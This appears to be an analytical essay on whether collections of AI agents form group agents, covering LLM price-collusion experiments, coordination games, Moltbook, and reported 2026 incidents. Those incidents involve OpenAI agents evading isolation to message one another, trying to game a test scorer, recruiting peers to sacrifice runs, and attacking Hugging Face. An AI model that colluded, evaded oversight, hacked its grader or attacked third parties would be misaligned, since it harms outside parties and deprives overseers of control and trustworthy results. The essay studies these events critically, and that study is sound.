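Q-learning programs have no beliefs about price wars that we could read. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models, mainly GPT-4, set prices in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each round, a model received the recent prices and profits and its own notes from the previous round, then wrote new plans and chose a price. In runs of 300 rounds, far fewer than Q-learning needs, pairs of models reached prices well above the competitive level.

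The instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes in them had a large effect on prices. Both versions asked for long-run profit. One also included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually brings in more sales, and models given this reminder charged less, though still more than competitive firms would. The models often wrote in their notes about wanting to avoid a price war, and Fish and colleagues found that this concern contributed to the high prices.

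These notes make it easier to ascribe attitudes to each model, but not to the pair. A model that writes "avoid a price war" may want only to protect its own firm, as instructed. To show that the two jointly want high prices, in Roelofs's sense, one would have to find concern about the rival's profit in the notes and check that it affected the prices. The sensitivity to wording is also evidence against the pair having a settled goal. If a sentence about sales can weaken the goal, it seems to depend mostly on what each model has been told.

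### Cautious traders with and without punishment

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) brought the question back to financial markets. It simulates several Q-learning programs that have some information about an asset's value. A program that trades heavily on this information moves the price, which reveals the information. The programs all earn more if they all trade cautiously, but each can earn still more by trading more heavily than the others.

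The programs learned to trade cautiously in two different ways. When there was little random trading by others, they treated an unexpectedly large price movement as a sign that someone had traded too much, and responded with a period of heavy trading that hurt everyone. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial intelligence". It works much like the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

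When there was a lot of random trading, the programs couldn't distinguish cheating from bad luck. They still ended up trading cautiously because of a bias in learning that the paper calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose that heavy trading earns 10 on average but varies wildly, while cautious trading reliably earns 8. A program with *α* = 0.1 that gives no weight to future profits has correctly estimated heavy trading at 10. Then it loses 90 in one unlucky round, and its new estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0. It switches to cautious trading and, if it has stopped experimenting, never corrects this estimate. If all the programs learn in this way, they all become cautious.

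An observer who saw only the profits could take either group for a cartel. Forcing one program to trade heavily would help to tell them apart, because programs in the first group sustain high profits through learned retaliation, while those in the second share a mistake. But this forced-deviation test can't show whether high profits are a goal of the group or only an equilibrium among its members.

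### When one firm has to lose

To do that, an experimenter would have to set the group's supposed goal against the interests of a member. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, both firms are alike, so maximising joint profit is good for each of them. Suppose instead that the second firm's costs rise from 1 to 1.5. The demand formula then gives these profits per round:

| | First firm | Second firm | Total |
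|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.467 |
| Joint profit is as high as possible | 0.506 | 0.068 | 0.574 |

A single agent that wanted the highest combined profit would raise the second firm's price until most of its customers left for the first firm, which has lower costs. The second firm would then earn less than if the two had competed. A program that maximizes only the second firm's profit has no reason to raise the price that far, unless the first firm can threaten the second with something worse than ordinary competition.

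If two programs settled on the second row without such a threat, and returned to it after a forced price change, we would have good reason to ascribe a goal to the pair. If the second program held out for at least 0.088, the high prices would be easier to explain as a bargain between two separate profit-seekers.

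## Loosely coupled bots and copies of one model

Pricing programs at least respond to each other's prices, but AI agents that run on the same language model can behave alike without responding to each other. An AI agent here is a language model that a program runs repeatedly so that it can search the web, write files or post messages. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. All the copies have the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to a text, so copies with similar instructions tend to do similar things.

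People also behave alike for shared reasons, as Searle's people in the park did when it rained, but their brains and memories differ. If a hundred strangers start using the same odd phrase on the same day, they probably picked it up from a common source, whereas a hundred copies of a model may use it just because the model writes that way.

### Agreement without contact

Suppose a model's copies choose option A 90% of the time under one wording of their instructions and 10% of the time under another. Each day the developer tosses a coin to decide which wording all the copies get. Over many days every copy chooses A about half the time, so an observer who doesn't know about the wordings would expect two independent copies to agree on half the days. They actually agree on

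0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of days, although neither has read a word from the other. The wording plays the part of the hidden signal in the example of the hundred bots.

In September 2026, researchers reported that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written thousands of posts on a dormant German wiki. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, asked how the agents had all found the same obscure site. One possibility he raised was that their shared training had led them there. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, researchers found more such sites partly by asking Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for them. This could work only if Sol's guesses resembled the agents' choices, as we would expect of closely related models that reason alike even when they run separately.

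### Cutting and shuffling the messages

To separate a common cause from interaction, an experimenter can change one and leave the other alone.

| Change | If a common cause makes the copies alike | If messages make them alike |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the messages | They stay alike | They drift apart |
| Give each copy messages from a different group | They stay alike | They follow the wrong messages |
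| Replace some copies with another model | The replacements behave differently | The replacements join in |
| Run each copy alone with the same instructions | The pattern appears anyway | The pattern disappears |

Shuffling the messages is usually a better control than removing them, because a copy that expects messages may behave oddly when it gets none. Replacing the model with a different one may not remove a shared habit, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

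Even when the tests reveal interaction, we can't infer a group agent, since drivers in a traffic jam also affect one another. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on maths problems. Some learned to cheat, the cheating suddenly spread to others, and a third set tried to counter it. This looks like real influence, but it left the agents working against one another.

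### Ten guesses and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) chose a task that agents can't reliably solve by all doing the same thing. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The copies can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

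Suppose the target is 123 and each of the ten copies halves the remaining range every time. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. They then guess 12 (120, too low), 18 (180, too high), 15 (150, too high) and 13 (130, too high). They can't reach 123 this way, because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. Seven copies could say 12 and three could say 13, but nobody can tell them which copies should say which number.

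The copies might still solve the game by chance. If each copy picked 12 or 13 with equal probability, exactly three would pick 13 in about 12% of rounds, and the group would have a 71% chance of solving the game within ten rounds. Riedl's preliminary experiments fit this. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. So solving the game isn't evidence that the copies coordinated.

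In the main experiment Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- **Plain:** The copies get the rules and advice to halve the range.
- **Persona:** Each copy also gets a character, such as Andrej, a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** Each copy gets a character and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

### More than the sum of the guesses

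Riedl's test uses *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For two agents, he divides the information that their present guesses give about their next ones into four parts:

total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundancy + synergy

*Redundancy* is information we can get from either agent alone, and *synergy* is information we can get only from both together. For example, we can't learn whether two tossed coins match by seeing one of them, but we can by seeing both, so the answer is one bit of synergy. Two copies that follow the same hidden instruction give us redundancy instead, since we learn nothing new about the instruction by looking at the second.

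A second test concerns the group's error, the amount by which the total misses the target:

score = information from the error now about the error next round − the sum of what each agent's guess tells us about the error next round

A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the separate guesses do, even when we add up the information from each guess. The test is well suited to copies of one model because copies that merely act alike tend to score badly. If all ten copies always make the same guess, and that guess gives one bit of information about the next error, the sum counts that bit ten times and the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

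Riedl compared the real scores with scores from records scrambled in two ways. He swapped guesses between agents within a round, which leaves the total unchanged but destroys any lasting roles. Separately, he rearranged short blocks of rounds, which breaks up coordination over longer stretches.

### What the prompts changed

The groups succeeded about equally often with all three prompts, but they got there in different ways.

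| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| What three agents together tell us about the next error | About nothing | About nothing | Clearly something |
| What the third agent adds to the best pair | Very little | About nothing | About nothing |

The agents' guesses were reliably related to the group's later error only with the theory-of-mind prompt. Agents given this prompt also differed most consistently from one another. For example, some regularly guessed higher than others. One wrote, "If my compañeros are clever, they'll flank me with 8 and 10." The agents' particular characters didn't seem to matter, so having characters may have helped mainly by giving identical copies a reason to differ.

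Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups that had both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) concludes that a group needs members who agree on the goal but contribute different things.

The evidence is weaker than these results suggest. On the test that uses the group's error, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Riedl obtained a highly significant result only by combining all the groups. The method may therefore detect a tendency across hundreds of groups, but it can't be used to determine whether one particular swarm is coordinated.

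The results for pairs also depend on how he analysed the data. When he sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed simple trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy but the theory-of-mind groups didn't. When he instead subtracted the behaviour of naive agents that only halve the range, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy. Those naive agents all make the same guess, so we can't tell from this comparison how much synergy would come from copies that follow the feedback separately, each with its own random errors.

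The success rate depended heavily on the model. With the theory-of-mind prompt, groups of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 5.5% for groups of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, whose guesses mostly swung between too high and too low. Agents running on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, often got stuck reasoning about what the others would do. Riedl reduced the problem by telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

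Riedl concludes that prompts can turn "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives". He adds that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition and also arises in very simple systems. Every agent had instructions to help its group reach the number, and the theory-of-mind prompt told each to complement the others. An observer can include those aims, and the feedback that connects the agents, in the member-level baseline. Riedl's test can show that the agents depend on one another in a way that similarity alone wouldn't produce, but a group can pass it without having a goal of its own.

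### Side by side on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a home page listing over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. On those figures, at least two in five agents had never written a post.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether the agents influenced one another. They first looked at votes. For each agent they took ten consecutive posts, picked out the most and least popular, and checked whether its next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. On average they weren't. The results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes among the posts.

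Li and colleagues then tested whether commenting on a post influences an agent. If it does, the agent's next 20 posts should resemble that post more than its previous 20 did. The average change was again about zero, and much the same as for a random post from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. This control matters because two agents may start writing about the same news without either influencing the other. Li and colleagues call this pattern "interaction without influence" and think an agent's posts mostly reflect its underlying model or its first instructions.

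The average meaning of a day's posts across the whole site soon settled and then hardly changed. This doesn't by itself show that the site was a community with a settled outlook, because the average of tens of thousands of unrelated posts will also be steady if the agents who write them don't change. Individual posts remained very different from one another, and no agents stayed influential for long. When the researchers asked on the site who the influential users were, the agents didn't agree and often cited things that didn't exist.

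These tests could miss some kinds of influence. An agent might answer a question helpfully in a comment, or learn a useful trick, without changing what its later posts are about. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents over the first month and found that they respond strongly to social rewards, converge on the norms of particular communities and enforce them. Both studies could be right if votes affect the frequency or format of agents' posts more than their topics. Convergence within a community is ambiguous, since agents with similar instructions may choose the same community, or each may separately imitate the posts it finds there. Enforcement is better evidence of interaction, because one agent has to respond to what another has done.

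Human involvement also makes the site's structure harder to interpret. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examines whether that structure comes from the agents' own interactions or from central promotion and outside coordination. The answer affects how we interpret a finding in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Agents might have agreed about which posts were good, or they might have voted for whatever the site showed them first.

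Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* warns that a human may have prompted any especially interesting post. Its author also tried an informal version of the independent run by asking his own agent to take part, and it wrote comments similar to the other agents'. This is weak evidence, because the agent may have imitated what it read on the site, but it suggests that an agent doesn't need a history in the community to sound like a member.

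### Eighteen thousand posts on a wiki

The agents on the German wiki seem to have made much more use of one another's messages. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts from May to July 2026. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 different names, but names aren't a reliable guide to the number of agents, which *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) puts at roughly a thousand. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and called it a case of misalignment.

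The agents were looking up facts on the web under time limits. A typical task had five questions. In one example an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then about 65 seconds for each later question. At first the agents posted lists of useful links. From 16 June they addressed one another directly, asked for answers and pooled results, and they made about 13,000 edits in a week.

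Pooling could help because the agents worked on different schedules. An ninh Thủ đô's *Nhóm tác nhân AI có liên hệ với OpenAI sử dụng wiki* explains that an agent that got a question early could leave the answer for others that got it in a later round. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* estimates that the typical lead was at most 3.4 hours, which is very long compared with 65 seconds. The paper leaves open whether the agents did better as a result.

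Some features of the posts are ambiguous because the agents are copies of one model. For example, the agents settled on common formats within a day. They may have copied the formats from one another, or the model may have kept producing the same ones. Reuters reported that agents had used at least ten more sites in this way. If the same formats appeared on sites whose agents hadn't seen the German wiki, the shared model would be the more likely explanation.

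The choice of pages to analyse can also make agents look coordinated. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that the wiki's front page, which agents repeatedly overwrote, can dominate statistics about the network. A researcher who links every pair of agents that edited the same page would get 4,950 links from one page with 100 editors, even if none of those editors read what the others wrote.

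When one agent asks a question and another answers it, shared weights don't explain how the first agent learns a fact it hadn't looked up. So the agents probably did interact on the wiki, although the four researchers could see only the posts and not the agents' reasoning.

### A shared board and many separate goals

No group goal is needed to explain why the agents read the board. Each agent had the goal of finishing its own task, and the board had answers. An agent could use them without any interest in who left them.

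Writing to the wiki is harder to explain. An agent may post early answers because it hopes to receive later ones in return. But noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* quotes a note instructing agents to post a result to the wiki first and then answer, within 13 seconds. The agent had to post first because it wouldn't be there after delivering its final answer. The post could therefore help only other agents, and it took some of the agent's own time.

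This is close to the test proposed for the pricing programs, in which the group's supposed goal conflicts with a member's interests. If agents kept posting first even when this made them miss their own deadlines, a wish to finish their own tasks wouldn't explain it. We would have to ascribe another goal, but each agent could still have that goal individually, such as helping other agents with the same questions. If one copy has that goal, the others probably have it too. In Roelofs's terms, the agents might then jointly want everyone to finish, without the pool itself wanting anything.

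A better reason to ascribe a goal to the pool would be that it assigned agents work that their own tasks didn't require, and they did it. Mowshowitz quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the four researchers, as saying that agents sent "lookahead parties", which comes close to describing this. But different schedules would put some agents ahead of others without anyone sending them. An experimenter could test for this by giving every agent the same schedule and seeing whether some still went ahead on behalf of the rest.

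The moderator's deletions already provide some evidence. One agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup that he would reach late. Murtuza also found that the published data link 62 recreated pages to earlier deletions. A pool that wanted to keep its answers would restore them, but so would an individual agent that still needed them. Where the posts reveal an agent's task, researchers could check whether it restored pages it no longer needed. If agents mostly restored pages they needed themselves, the board was a shared resource that they maintained mainly for their own use.

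## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, a separate group of OpenAI agents was taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents on the German wiki left only their posts behind, but outside investigators could also read what each of these agents wrote to itself as it worked.

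Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced the attack on Hugging Face to an attempt to cheat on a test. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the test's target programs couldn't be broken into in the way the instructions required. Agents stuck on one of these looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. In the process, they formed teams, assigned one another work and called themselves a "collective", and some gave up their own runs to help it.

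### Six days with the records

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long to read in that time, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

This is a particular problem for anyone asking whether the agents formed a group agent. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and Wijk and colleagues worried that its summaries exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They also had Sol search every transcript for team structures, but didn't have time to read much of what it found.

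About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. OpenAI shut this model down after the incident, so the investigators couldn't question it or rerun any part of the week under different conditions. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published text.

### What each agent wanted

The rush to join the attack shows how much the member-level baseline explains. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers and another confirmed that it worked. About 20% of the 533 agents active on the message board in that period were already taking part, and that share soon rose above 90%.

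Sol classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the results carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
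| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Almost all of these agents had a reason connected with their own task, and three quarters joined without mentioning an assignment. An observer who knew that each agent wanted to pass, had probably given up on passing honestly and could read the board would have predicted the rush. She could also have predicted it by saying that the collective wanted to get into Hugging Face, but her description would have been no shorter. If a tenth of the agents stayed out, either description needs about 250 bits (533 × H(0.1)) to record which ones.

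The wish to pass explains less of what the agents did for one another on ordinary days. They mostly shared their discoveries freely, even when this didn't clearly help with their own tasks. An agent that cared only about its own task would have read a great deal and posted little. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades, and didn't notice agents using others' work while withholding their own.

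The observer therefore has to add a second desire, to help other agents. In a talk covered by SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), Eric Wallace of OpenAI said the agents thought that helping the group "could save everyone time as a whole". Each agent can have this desire individually, as Roelofs's villagers do, so it still belongs in the baseline.

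### Giving up a run for the collective

Some agents went further than sharing. Learning more about the scorer and the test programs required experiments that could ruin the task, or end the run, of any agent that tried them. The main coordinator often told a long-running agent to act as a recruiter. The recruiter then looked for agents that had used up most of their budget, the amount of work they could do before they had to stop.

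One recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective," but later tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, saying that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The recruit noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues couldn't say for certain whether it ran the experiment.

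Andrew Hall, who studies political economy at Anthropic, called such behaviour "rational sacrifice" for the greater good, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). It looks like the case that was missing from the experiments with pricing programs, in which the group's supposed goal conflicts with a member's interests. But how much a sacrifice shows depends on what the agent thinks it is giving up. An agent that cares a little about its peers should volunteer if

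*p* < *w* × *n* × *g*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of passing, *w* is the weight it gives to a peer's success compared with its own, *n* is the number of peers the experiment would help, and *g* is how much it would raise each one's chance. Suppose the experiment would raise the chances of 300 peers by one percentage point each, so that *n* × *g* is 3. An agent with a 2% chance of passing will volunteer if it cares about each peer even 1% as much as about itself, while an agent with a 50% chance has to care about each peer at least a sixth as much.

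Most of the volunteers whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues quote had little to lose by volunteering, or thought they did. Many had little budget left. Others had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and believed that the scorer would fail them for it, which the agents called being "poisoned". One poisoned agent with a very large budget hesitated because volunteering would forfeit its chance of passing. It volunteered after concluding that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero".

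An agent that thought it could still pass behaved differently. It had been the first to propose one kind of risky experiment, and it prepared to run a more ambitious version on itself. Then it estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its task, and called it off minutes before it finished. If the collective had a goal that overrode its members' goals, we would expect more sacrifices by agents that thought they could still pass.

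Decision theory offers another way to explain the volunteers without a group agent. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz remarked that the agents did "strange decision-theoretic" things. He doesn't elaborate there, but one such line of thought is easy to reconstruct. An agent that knows the others reason as it does may treat its own choice as a choice for all of them. Before it knows who will be recruited, even a selfish agent would want everyone to follow the rule that those with least to lose run the experiments, since it would probably benefit. Once recruited, it can no longer benefit and has to decide whether to stick to the rule. The reluctant recruit's appeal to fairness fits both this account and simple altruism.

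### A false belief about grading

The poisoned agents probably had more to lose than they thought. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of founding the board, and could have got perfect scores by submitting them. Instead they spent days trying to get past a check that apparently didn't exist. Some agents gave up their runs as worthless, though those runs may have been certain to pass.

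The agents on the board did correct some of their other false beliefs, as the attitude-to-fact standard requires. Their containers (the sealed-off environments in which they ran) sometimes reset without warning. Some agents blamed memory errors, until others reported resets in containers with plenty of free memory. Another agent claimed that the resets came at regular intervals and predicted the next wave, but the prediction failed and others quickly rejected the theory. Later, one agent set up automatic logs to collect better evidence.

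The correction didn't stop every agent from repeating the mistake. After two large waves of resets, a different agent again inferred a regular interval. It warned others that a third wave was coming and persuaded them to speed up their plans, but no wave came at the time it had predicted.

The belief about grading lasted throughout the period Wijk and colleagues studied. It came from a published paper about the test, and many agents may have formed it separately by reading that paper. They also passed it on. The agent that founded the board told its successor that the scorer was strict, and others warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks. Either way, agreement among hundreds of copies of one model adds little to what a single copy would have concluded from the same paper.

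The two beliefs seem to differ mainly in the evidence available. Any agent could report a reset, but no agent learned its grade, because each stopped running once it submitted its answer. One aim of the agents' risky experiments was to get word back about whether the scorer had passed the agent that ran them. Their failure to correct the belief is therefore only weak evidence that they were collectively irrational.

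Their success with the resets is equally weak evidence of a rational group. Individual agents noticed the counterexamples and changed their own minds, much as traders correct the prices on a betting exchange. To attribute a belief to the board itself, we would need a case in which the agents acted on a view established on the board that most of them didn't share.

### One board or two

In early July OpenAI accidentally ran something close to an intervention test. Agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal service since May, and on 4 July they overloaded it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had cleared the message board and patched the flaw by 6 July, and believed it had solved the problem. It restarted its experiments the next day. By the evening of 8 July agents were exchanging messages again, by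 another route.

The earliest runs in the investigators' main records began on the evening of 7 July, after OpenAI had erased every message on the old board. There is no sign that the agents in these runs knew about that board. The founder of the new board had an impossible task, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and left a request for ideas. SC Media describes this as the agents re-establishing their board. The new board would be impressive evidence of robustness if one collective had lost its means of communication and found another.

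It didn't know that a smaller board had started some hours earlier that day. The agents also invented personal mailboxes twice within about five hours, apparently independently. Nobody used the first mailbox, but the second caught on. Collusion.wiki's researchers likewise believe that the agents on the German wiki were distinct from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. So similar agents seem to come up with the same solutions whenever they are in the same position.

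A habit stored in the model's weights could have survived the erasure. OpenAI says it began training the model behind the attack, along with several others, during May and June, when agents were already leaving messages. If training rewarded runs in which an agent got help from others, later copies would be quicker to look for help. The adaptation would then have come from training rather than from a collective that persisted through the change.

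There was more continuity after 8 July. When the founder was running low on budget, it gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more budget left, and this agent became the main coordinator. Agents that found the board after 13 July adopted earlier agents' method of signing messages. In both cases the board's records provided continuity between one set of agents and the next, as the housing cooperative's minutes do.

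The board held up less well when it suddenly lost members. At about 01:30 on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Sol had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Something outside the board had probably ended their runs. The attack then dwindled, perhaps because it had depended on a few agents. But the remaining agents had another reason to lose interest, since they had found nothing useful about the scorer.

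An experimenter could start two sets of new copies, one with the old board and one with an empty board, to test whether a goal persists between generations of agents or each generation forms it anew. If both sets took up the same projects in the same order, the projects would come from the model and the tasks. If only the set with the old board continued the old projects, even when given different tasks, the goal would have been passed on through the board.

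### Delegation, vetoes and precedents

There is a lot to examine inside the group. The main coordinator decided early on to build a way of delegating work instead of doing everything itself, and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by the 11th, when other coordinators took over much of the work. Agents often passed parts of an assignment on to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

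These figures count against the suspicion that the collective was really one agent and its helpers. They also show that most of the work didn't pass through any centre. If we go by how messages began, only about 5% of the messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify were mainly about coordination. About half shared information or ideas, and a quarter were requests.

The agents developed rules for sharing tools and files. An agent could own a file, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, only one agent was allowed to change a certain shared file. The file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. A second agent had a copy but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up what a teammate had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked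 the second agent.

This small team has a better claim to be a group agent than the board as a whole. Someone who knew the team's rule and precedent could have predicted what the second agent would do without knowing anything else about that agent, just as the accountant predicts the cooperative's vote. But the member-level baseline can also include the rule and the precedent, and the only evidence for the team's claim is a single anecdote.

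In other cases the rules worked badly. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none came. Another told everyone to hold off but found that someone had overwritten its work anyway. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically. However, at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

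Agents could also refuse. One concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept taking part but decided not to touch the company's running machines because of the ethical risk. A third considered emailing an outside researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the board for consent. One agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. Such cases were rare, and most agents that had ethical doubts carried on.

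The refusals are compatible with there being a group agent, since employees sometimes refuse too. The vetoed email even supports there being one, because an agent changed its plans to fit an objection from the group. But only one agent had objected, and the board had no vote, constitution or other settled way of deciding whose objection counted. Different coordinators also pursued different projects. The messages guided the agents' actions, unlike the file that no ticket bot reads, but they expressed many agents' goals at once.

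The agents called themselves a "collective", but this doesn't establish whether together they formed a single agent. Soon after founding the board, its founder was amazed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment and concluded that they were a collective. It apparently didn't realise that they were answering its own request for help. David Rein, a METR employee who didn't work on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs" in its systems. This seems a fair description of the board, but a society of agents isn't necessarily an agent itself.

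Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 16 doesn't settle it either, since agents that read the board may not count as having fixed policies.

### Models trained to achieve things together

These agents cooperated far more readily than the language models on Moltbook, and OpenAI had trained some of its models to cooperate. In interviews reported by Understanding AI, Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said that OpenAI now sometimes trains models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown said this training was very difficult. Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents distracted them.

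OpenAI says that most of its training and testing still keeps agents apart, and only a fraction lets them delegate work and communicate. A researcher there told Wijk and colleagues that agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate, and that this might explain why they treated requests from strangers on the board like instructions. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't allow them to pursue the question.

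Training of this kind could support either side of the argument about group agency. If OpenAI rewards a team for its joint result, training shapes how the team behaves, much as natural selection shaped how bee swarms choose a home. It would then be reasonable to ask what the team is trying to achieve. But the agents in July each had a separate task, and nobody had set the board an objective or rewarded it for reaching one. At most, they brought habits learned in teams to a group of strangers, as a retired firefighter might organise her neighbours in a flood. Those habits would belong to the individual agents, so they strengthen the member-level baseline.

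They would also make the volunteers less puzzling. A model that has often done well by putting a team's result first may keep acting that way even when there is no team result to share. But Mowshowitz described the agents as doing things nobody had trained them to do, and no public information shows how much joint training the internal model received. OpenAI removed some details of that model's training from the investigators' text.

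According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and expects this could take weeks or months. One useful experiment would be to train two versions of the same model, only one with joint objectives, and give copies of each an empty board and an impossible task. If only the jointly trained copies gave up their runs for one another, the sacrifices would be a product of that training. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with the model that led the attack, and OpenAI has also restricted its own researchers' access to it.
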